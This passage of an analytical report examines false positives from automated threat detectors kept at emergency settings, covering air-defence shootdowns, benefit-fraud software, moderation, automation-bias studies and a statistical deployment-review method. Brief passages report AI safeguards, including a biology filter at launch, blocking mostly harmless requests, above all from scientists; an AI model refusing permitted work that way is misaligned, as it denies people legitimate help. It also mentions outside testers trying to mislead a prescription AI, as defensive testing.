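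| Flight PS752, 2020 | American counterstrike | Scheduled airliners | 10 to 43 seconds | No | Passengers and crew | Soon after | Unknown |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Massed missile attack | Friendly jets, real missiles | Short, but enough to check | No | Friendly aircrew | Within minutes | Navy repaired equipment |
| Flight J2-8243, 2024 | Ukrainian drones | Drones and an airliner | Unknown | No | Passengers and crew | Unknown | Unknown |
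| Border lasers, 2026 | Cheap drones in large numbers | Smugglers' drones, a balloon, a government drone | Unknown | No, but the loss is small | The object's owner | Within days | No, use has spread |
| California benefits, 2020 | Organised identity theft | Honest and false claims | Days to weeks | Partly, by back pay | Claimants | Weeks later or never | Partly, in 2022 |
| Michigan benefits, 2013–2015 | Ordinary benefit fraud | Mostly honest claimants | No deadline | Partly, by refunds | Claimants | Up to years later | Yes, in 2015 |
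| Card payments | Constant fraud | One fraud per 6,500 payments | Moments, longer with a step-up check | Usually | Customers, shops, banks | Seldom, after a refusal | Banks adjust it continually |
| YouTube, 2020 | Harmful videos, with few reviewers | Ordinary uploads | More than staff could spare | Mostly, on appeal | Uploaders | After an appeal | Yes |
| Meta, 2023 | Surge of hateful and violent posts | News, grief and argument as well | Moments | Partly, on appeal | Users | After an appeal | Not within nine weeks |
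| AI safeguards | Persistent attackers | Almost all harmless requests | Moments | Usually | Users, above all scientists | Mainly from complaints | Partly, within months |

Lack of time explains less than one might expect. Michigan had no deadline, yet it later reversed 85% of the findings its computer had made without human involvement. Banks decide within moments and do comparatively well.

Operators also tend to discover the worst mistakes fastest. The loss of an aircraft prompts an inquiry almost immediately, but an agency that never hears from the claimants it wronged can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

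### Four causes and the cases that show them

Some systems used criteria that were too broad for where they were deployed. The clearest example is Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which a Tornado happened to meet in 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls being told by an engineer that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the air is crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but it changed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War. California's fraud software and the launch version of Fable 5's biology filter also had criteria that many harmless people met.

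In the Vincennes, Tehran, Gettysburg and Meta cases, a recent attack had led people to think further threats more likely. This expectation was often reasonable. Gettysburg's crew, for instance, probably judged the threat well but miscounted their own jets.

In most of the cases, innocent people also had no working way to identify themselves. The pilot of Iran Air Flight 655 probably never heard the warnings, the Tornado's IFF had failed, and Californians could not get through to the benefits office. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing on the Patriot losses called for controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft. Card payments differ most here, because a step-up check lets honest customers quickly prove who they are.

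Finally, some operators lose nothing from their false positives. California's benefits agency lost nothing when it withheld an honest person's money, and Michigan could collect penalties from people it wrongly accused. This cause explains the Patriot and Gettysburg losses poorly, because those crews fired at their own side and the armed forces lost people and aircraft they had every reason to protect. Holding operators liable for false positives will not help a crew that cannot tell friend from enemy.

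Several cases are poor examples of a system left in its attack setting during ordinary traffic. Gettysburg was under real attack. Michigan faced no surge of fraud, and its system relied on bad arithmetic. YouTube in 2020 was short of reviewers. The drone at Fort Hancock was lost mainly because one agency had not told another about a flight, and nobody has established why J2-8243 was hit. Vincennes is a strong example only if Admiral Crowe was right that the crew's misreadings made little difference.

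The best examples are the Tornado, the balloon near El Paso and Fable 5's filters at launch. California and Meta became better examples as the emergency receded, because both kept their emergency settings.

### Whether a human check solves the problem

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control. The crew of the Vincennes already had full control, and several of them reported that the airliner was diving while the ship's computers recorded it climbing.

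*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output, and states that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official investigation does not support the claim about identification. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, but it measured the altitude correctly, and the crew overrode that data.

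Patriot's second shootdown of a friendly aircraft in 2003 is an even better test, because commanders had already added a human check. According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that the automatic mode could not fire before someone took a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down.

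Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. That seems right here, because the person responsible for the check either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a demonstration by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose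 how often it erred, so these figures do not predict error rates in a hospital.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested real software that looks for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in the brain. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained a false alert. At the locations of those alerts, the three least experienced readers confidently ruled out an aneurysm in 63% of their readings without the software and 23% with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 63% either way.

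The software also helped the beginners, who read faster and found 100% of the real aneurysms, up from 69%. Removing it would therefore do harm too. But if the beginners' job was to reject false alerts, they did it badly, and the Army tended to put beginners in key Patriot positions.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct AI advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8. On those averages, advice helps overall if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, whom wrong advice hurt more, the figure is about 42%. Alarms in ordinary traffic can be right far less often than that. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large computer-security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real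 attacks. The comparison is rough, because the X-ray advice included all-clears as well as alarms.

Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles air defence. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, giving them seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 young members of the public from nine countries.

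In all trials with the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to training, and they surveyed the public three years before the cadets.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which suggests that it includes trials in which people kept an answer the AI already agreed with.

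### What happens when threats are rare

Reviewers can also err in the other direction. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for a target among other objects miss it more often when targets are rare. In later experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%. In a mobile game about airport screening, players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

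*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The average shift toward answering "absent" was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but it may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

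These searchers are behaving sensibly to some extent. If the share of targets falls from 50% to 2% and both errors are equally bad, a searcher should require evidence 49 times as strong before answering "present". The shift is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with a bomb in a suitcase.

People's thresholds can move the other way as well. Wolfe and colleagues had people search through long blocks with few targets and no feedback. Between these, they inserted short blocks with many targets and told people whether each answer was right. The searchers went on reporting targets more readily after targets became rare again. This effect is useful for baggage screeners. It also suggests that intensive drills against attackers may make a missile crew more likely to report an airliner as a threat during the months that follow.

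Feedback also affects how people respond when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widened their idea of a target as real targets became scarce. A moderator or fraud investigator who rarely hears about mistakes might do the same, although the studies of search tasks mostly found no such widening.

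Outside the laboratory, frequent false alerts can lead people to dismiss nearly all alerts. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important alert.

### When a check adds information

A human check helps only if the reviewer has time to learn something the machine did not know or notice something it got wrong. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this was often too slow for ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot out of action. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. If a threat leaves only seconds to respond, requiring a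 person's approval may disable the defence or lead to approval without a real check. Keeping harmless traffic out of range is then a better protection.

The reviewer also needs an independent source of information. Michigan's investigators had plenty of time but worked from the same averaged wages as the computer. On Vincennes, three other people supported the false report of a descent, but the U.S. Department of Defense investigation could not establish that they had done so independently. If they were repeating one person's misreading, their agreement added little evidence. Answering before seeing a system's output probably also protects a reviewer's independence. Kahn's participants did this, while Kim's readers had to look at the software's marks first, but the two experiments differ too much to prove the point.

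Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the system. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an alert even if they doubted it. Another said that AI findings unsettled referring doctors, so radiologists had to justify a contrary opinion. Reviewers need this permission before a mistake happens. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot officer who did not stop the missile that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought this unfair because the Army had taught its crews to trust the system.

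### What nobody counts

Apart from card payments, most of these cases are known because something went wrong, so they help explain how systems fail but are nearly useless for estimating how often. The order to label aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies made a disaster more likely, but other American ships in the Gulf in 1988 had the same order and did not shoot down airliners. USS Sides watched the aircraft that Vincennes destroyed and held fire.

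The same problem affects the four causes. Even if a missing channel appears in most disasters, it could be just as common in deployments where no disaster occurred. Testing this would require records of those deployments, which few organisations keep or publish.

The record also lacks near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode nearly led crews to fire on friendly aircraft in 1991. Because nobody died, the Army left that war more confident in the system. If it had counted those incidents, it might have recognized the danger 12 years before the Tornado was shot down.

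Uncounted successes bias the picture in the other direction, so a collection of disasters tends to make strict settings look worse than they are. The Defense Science Board could list the nine missiles that Patriot engaged, but nobody can identify the thieves whom an identity check deterred from filing a claim, or the people who gave up on making a weapon when a chatbot refused to help.

Card payments, on the other hand, may look better than they are, because hardly anyone counts the wrong refusals.

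## What a deployment review should establish before an AI system is used among civilians

A deployment review decides whether, where and on what conditions an organisation may use a system. It should mainly work out in advance how many harmless people the system will strike in the new setting, and whether those people can get the mistake corrected in time. Reviewers often have the information they need. Long before the shootdowns, the Army's tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications, and the Navy knew that airliners flew from Bandar Abbas.

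### The review in seven steps

1. Estimate the base rate in the new setting by investigating a random sample of everything the system will see. Past alarms are a poor substitute, because they include only items that somebody already suspected.

2. Measure the false-positive rate on harmless traffic from that setting. Practical Dermatology's *The State of AI in Dermatology* describes a skin-cancer detector, DermaSensor, that caught 96.5% of cancers in its main study and also flagged 79.3% of harmless lesions. The study included only lesions that doctors already wanted to biopsy, so neither figure shows how the device would perform on ordinary moles. The traffic must also include whatever the system is likely to confuse with a threat, which for the Texas lasers meant balloons and government drones as well as airliners.

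3. Convert the rate into people. Multiply the number of harmless items per week by the false-positive rate, then by the share of false positives that lead to real harm.

4. Compare that number with the staff available for reviews and appeals. If a system flags 1,000 people a week and staff can clear 600, the queue grows by 400 a week, and after six months a newly flagged person waits more than four months.

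5. Run the system without power to act. It scores real traffic while staff investigate what it would have flagged. An air-defence battery can do this near a busy airport with its launchers disconnected, and its crew can count the airliners that the computer labels as missiles.

6. Release the system in stages, starting with a small share of traffic. Write down beforehand which results will permit the next stage and which will end the trial.

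7. Give any emergency threshold an expiry date and a named owner. When the date arrives, the system returns to its routine setting unless the owner signs a renewal with fresh figures for the base rate and the number of people harmed. EU payment law does something similar when it withdraws an exemption from providers whose fraud rate stays too high.

Reviewers should reopen the review whenever the software, the threshold, the setting or the system's response changes, because any of these changes can invalidate an earlier estimate. A change in the response is easy to overlook, as when a filter that used to require a code begins to close accounts.

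### How many clean trials prove a low error rate

Suppose a system makes an error in a fraction *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, the answer is simple when *n* is large:

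95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A clean record rules out error rates above the bound, but the actual rate may be far lower. Errors raise the bound quickly, to about 4.7 ÷ *n* with one error and about 7.8 ÷ *n* with three. A single error in 300,000 trials therefore means that the trials have not yet shown a rate below 1 in 100,000.

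Axelsson's imaginary computer installation needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be genuine. Proving that rate would take about 300,000 trials without a false alarm. The installation's computers write a million log records a day, so if each record counted as a trial, they would supply that many in about seven hours. Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties for 99% of its engagements in 2003 to be correct. Proving that would have taken about 1.35 million sorties without an error, 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the campaign.

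Testers can get a large sample by replaying recorded traffic. When threats are very rare, they can assume nearly all of it is harmless and check only the items the system flags. This lets them count false positives but not missed threats, because nobody has looked for threats among the unflagged items.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The company published its stages and the tests for moving between them, so the pilot is a useful example of staged release even though it has nothing to do with attackers.

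The AI chooses from approved treatments using photographs of the patient's face and answers to medical questions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it treats only adults, cannot prescribe oral drugs and does not handle severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

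- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

To advance, the AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

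If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the first 500 contained none, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 167. That would be decent evidence for an acne cream but very poor evidence for a drug that can kill.

The company's tests for advancing do not require a perfect record. The AI would pass the first gate with five disagreements in 100 cases, although its true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but a system with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would, by chance, fall short of 95 in 100 about one time in five. A system that prescribes carelessly could also meet the requirement of no serious adverse events. If careless prescribing seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing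 no such harm among 500 patients.

Correlated errors weaken even these bounds. The 3/*n* rule treats each patient as a new test, but 50 patients with the same skin type, photographed in the same poor light, may all succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of trials:

effective trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *m* is the size of each group of similar cases and *r* is the correlation between errors within a group. If the 500 patients fell into 50 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 91 independent patients. The bound would rise from 0.6% to about 3.3%, slightly higher than the bound from 100 independent patients.

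A fault may also affect a kind of patient who never appeared in the trial. If that kind makes up one in 500 of the public, there is a 37% chance that the first 500 patients will include none of them. A software update can introduce new faults, so trials of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they notice only 80% of the AI's errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75% after 500 patients with no recorded errors.

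An earlier Utah pilot deals with one part of this problem better. It lets an AI made by Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, but a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore. A perfect record would limit the error rate to at most about 1.2% for each class. Because each class is checked separately, thousands of easy renewals in one could not hide mistakes in another. About three months after launch, practitioners still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. That is a reason to test a system against attackers even when most of its users are patients.

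Before the acne pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review becomes occasional after the early stages. The concern is reasonable. If the acne AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and two were wrong, a 10% sample would catch one error about every five months. The review of all side effects should catch some of the others, but only if patients notice and report their side effects. But checking every prescription indefinitely would remove most of the benefit, and reviewers who see a machine's answer first tend to follow it. A better compromise would be to sample unusual cases much more heavily than routine ones.

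Utah's legal terms are stronger than its statistics. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the activities in the company's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all parties. The company also cannot use its terms of service to escape legal liability for harm caused by the AI, so it has a financial reason to count its mistakes. The AI office cannot approve a pilot without the signature of the head of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

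### A worked review of a fraud detector

The numbers in this example are invented. A national pension agency receives 50,000 requests a week to change the bank account that receives a pension. During a wave of identity theft, one request in ten came from a thief. The agency bought an AI detector that caught 96% of the thieves and flagged 2% of honest requests. The agency stopped payment to everyone flagged until they proved who they were.

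This was a reasonable emergency measure. Without the detector, thieves would have stolen a payment from 5,000 pensioners a week. With it, they stole from 200, and the agency wrongly stopped payment to 900. The wave has passed, and the agency wants to keep the detector running.

The reviewers first estimate the base rate of fraud. Staff telephone 6,000 randomly chosen applicants on numbers already on file and find six frauds, or one in 1,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.04% and 0.22%. At one in 1,000, thieves now make 50 requests a week instead of 5,000.

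Next, the reviewers run the detector on the 5,994 honest requests from the same sample. It flags 180 of them, or 3%, because many routine requests come from people who have just moved and whose records no longer match. At that rate, it would flag about 1,500 honest people a week along with 48 thieves, so its precision would be about 3%, compared with 84% during the emergency.

The agency's 12 reviewers can together clear 480 cases a week. With 1,548 flags arriving each week, the queue would grow by more than 1,000 cases a week, and after ten weeks a newly flagged pensioner would wait about five months for a review. The emergency setting therefore fails the capacity check, regardless of its benefits.

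The reviewers then consider a stricter threshold, which flags 12 of the 5,994 honest requests, or 0.2%. It catches 70% of confirmed frauds from the emergency. They also consider a gentler response, in which the agency could keep paying into the old account until it has confirmed the new one. An honest person would then go without money only if their old account had closed, which is true of about one honest applicant in ten.

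A stolen payment and a wrongly stopped payment both leave a pensioner without money, so the reviewers add the two counts together. Their figures are based on the assumption that staff clear each case before a second payment is due, which makes the emergency setting look better than it is.

| Option | Honest people flagged per week | Thieves stopped, out of 50 | Pensioners who miss a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
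| Emergency threshold, stop payment | 1,500 | 48 | 1,502 |
| Emergency threshold, pay the old account | 1,500 | 48 | 152 |
| Stricter threshold, stop payment | 100 | 35 | 115 |
| Stricter threshold, pay the old account | 100 | 35 | 25 |
| Detector off | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Keeping the emergency system unchanged would harm 30 times as many pensioners as switching it off. Only the stricter threshold with payment to the old account does better than no detector. The five options rank the same at both ends of the base rate's range.

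The agency's finance director objects that each thief costs €1,000 and that the stricter threshold lets 13 more through every week. If the agency pays the old account under both settings, the emergency threshold would save an extra €13,000 a week but leave 127 more pensioners without a payment. The reviewers reject this trade, which would save about €100 for each additional pensioner left unpaid and require the agency to triple its review staff.

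They then run the stricter setting for four weeks without letting it act on requests. It flags 575 of 200,000 requests. Staff telephone all 575 people, block the 135 frauds they confirm, and find that the other 440 requests were honest. This is close to the predicted rate, but 90 of the honest requests were flagged because one small bank had merged with another and issued its customers new account numbers. A merger involving a large bank could cause thousands of these errors in a week.

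The reviewers therefore add an alarm that sounds if the detector flags more than 300 people in a week. The alarm should not switch the detector off, because a thief could then disable the detector by launching an attack large enough to trigger the alarm. When it sounds, staff telephone 30 of the flagged people, chosen at random. Nearly all of them will be honest if a bank merger caused the surge, whereas most will not be if the cause was an attack. If all 30 are honest, the 3/*n* rule puts the share of thieves among the flagged requests below about 10%.

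The review approves the detector at the stricter threshold, with payments continuing to the old account. The detector will handle 5% of requests for four weeks, then 25% for eight weeks, then all of them. During the first stage, the agency expects to flag about 20 honest people in total and will stop and investigate if it flags more than 30. It will also stop if more than one case in ten takes longer than two working days to clear.

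The head of payments takes charge of the emergency threshold and may restore it for 14 days at a time, while the agency keeps paying old accounts. On the figures above, the emergency threshold does less harm than the stricter threshold once about 1.1% of requests are fraudulent, roughly ten times the present rate. To check for a rise in fraud, staff telephone 300 random applicants. Finding three or more frauds would be strong evidence of a new attack, since only about one sample in 280 would contain that many at the present rate. The agency must also arrange extra reviewers in advance, because the emergency threshold would flag about 2,000 people a week at the 1.1% fraud rate.

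### What existing rules require

Four sets of rules cover parts of this procedure. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs the US military's autonomous weapons. A White House budget office memo, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. The EU AI Act puts legal duties on companies and public bodies that supply or use high-risk systems. The table describes each text as of the date shown, and later amendments could change the answers.

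| Rule | Testing in the place of use | False-positive estimate | New review after a change of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 revision) | Requires realistic operational conditions, not the actual site | No rate required | Yes, for weapons that need senior approval |
| Memo M-25-21 (2025) | Tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Not specifically | Requires monitoring for changes in context and a plan for reassessment |
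| NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | Recommends conditions similar to the place of use | Suggests it as one measure of accuracy | Recommends periodic review |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Data must suit the intended setting, and field tests are optional | Requires accuracy figures, but not this one specifically | Yes, if the change alters the purpose for which the system was assessed |

The Pentagon directive comes closest to addressing the problem of a weapon moved to a new place. A weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its intended environment, mission or targets change substantially. But the directive exempts some defensive systems from senior review, though not from testing. These include supervised systems that protect a staffed base against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption makes sense for a base under fire. But it depends on the kind of attack the weapon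 is meant to stop, not on how many airliners fly nearby, so a base beside a city airport could apparently use the same exemption as one in a desert.

The White House memo requires an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. These requirements would have addressed several of the failures in California and Michigan if they had applied to state agencies. However, the memo does not require agencies to calculate how many people will need to appeal, and it excludes national security systems.

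The EU AI Act's definition of a system's purpose includes the intended context of use, so a change of setting can trigger a new assessment. The Act excludes military systems, but its introductory text says that a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian purposes or law enforcement. A deployment review should concentrate on that transition. For many high-risk systems, public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected and how long and how often the system will be used. This is the closest any of the four comes to requiring the number of people harmed per week.

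Most of these EU duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The credit scoring entry in the Act's high-risk list excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

None of the four requires an expiry date for an emergency threshold. An organisation could comply with all of them and still leave an attack setting in place for years, as long as it kept monitoring the results. Adding a date and an owner would take very little work.

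### Reviewing a system during an emergency

The usual objection to such a review is that an attack may come before it is finished. This objection has become official policy for American defences against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a November memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

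The same record should include both the harm caused by delay and the expected number of mistaken shots. An attack that gets through during a review can do as much harm as a mistaken shot, so delays are worth recording. But officials who must report every delay, and not the expected number of mistaken shots, will learn to approve requests quickly.

In the pension example, the objection is right during the wave of theft. The emergency setting spared about 3,900 pensioners a week, so each day of delay would have harmed more than 550 people, and the agency was right to act first and review later. In routine traffic, however, the same setting harms about 1,450 more people a week than having no detector, which is more than 200 for each day without a review.

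An emergency review can also be very short. Running a detector on 300 recent honest cases may take less than an hour, and if it flags none of them, that puts an upper bound of about 1% on the false-positive rate. This test is too crude for approving a missile, but it would have exposed the problem with California's fraud software, which flagged at least 6% of honest claims. A sample of 300 would have contained about 18 false positives. The state could have run a rough test on claims from thousands of honest people, because it had been checking new claimants' identities for two months before the mass freeze.

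In an emergency, a reviewer should demand more evidence when the harm can't be undone. An agency can start asking thousands of people for a code after an afternoon of testing, because it can drop the request the next day if it proves useless. It should need much more evidence before it stops their income. A test of a few hundred cases can't justify letting a system fire at aircraft near an airport, so that review has to happen in peacetime, along with the decision about who will stop the flights.

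An expiry date also creates a risk, because it may fall in the middle of an attack. The owner needs a deputy who can sign a renewal at night, and the agency should keep the date secret from anyone who might time an attack to it. If nobody signs, the system should fall back to its routine threshold and keep running, so a forgotten renewal weakens the defence without switching it off.
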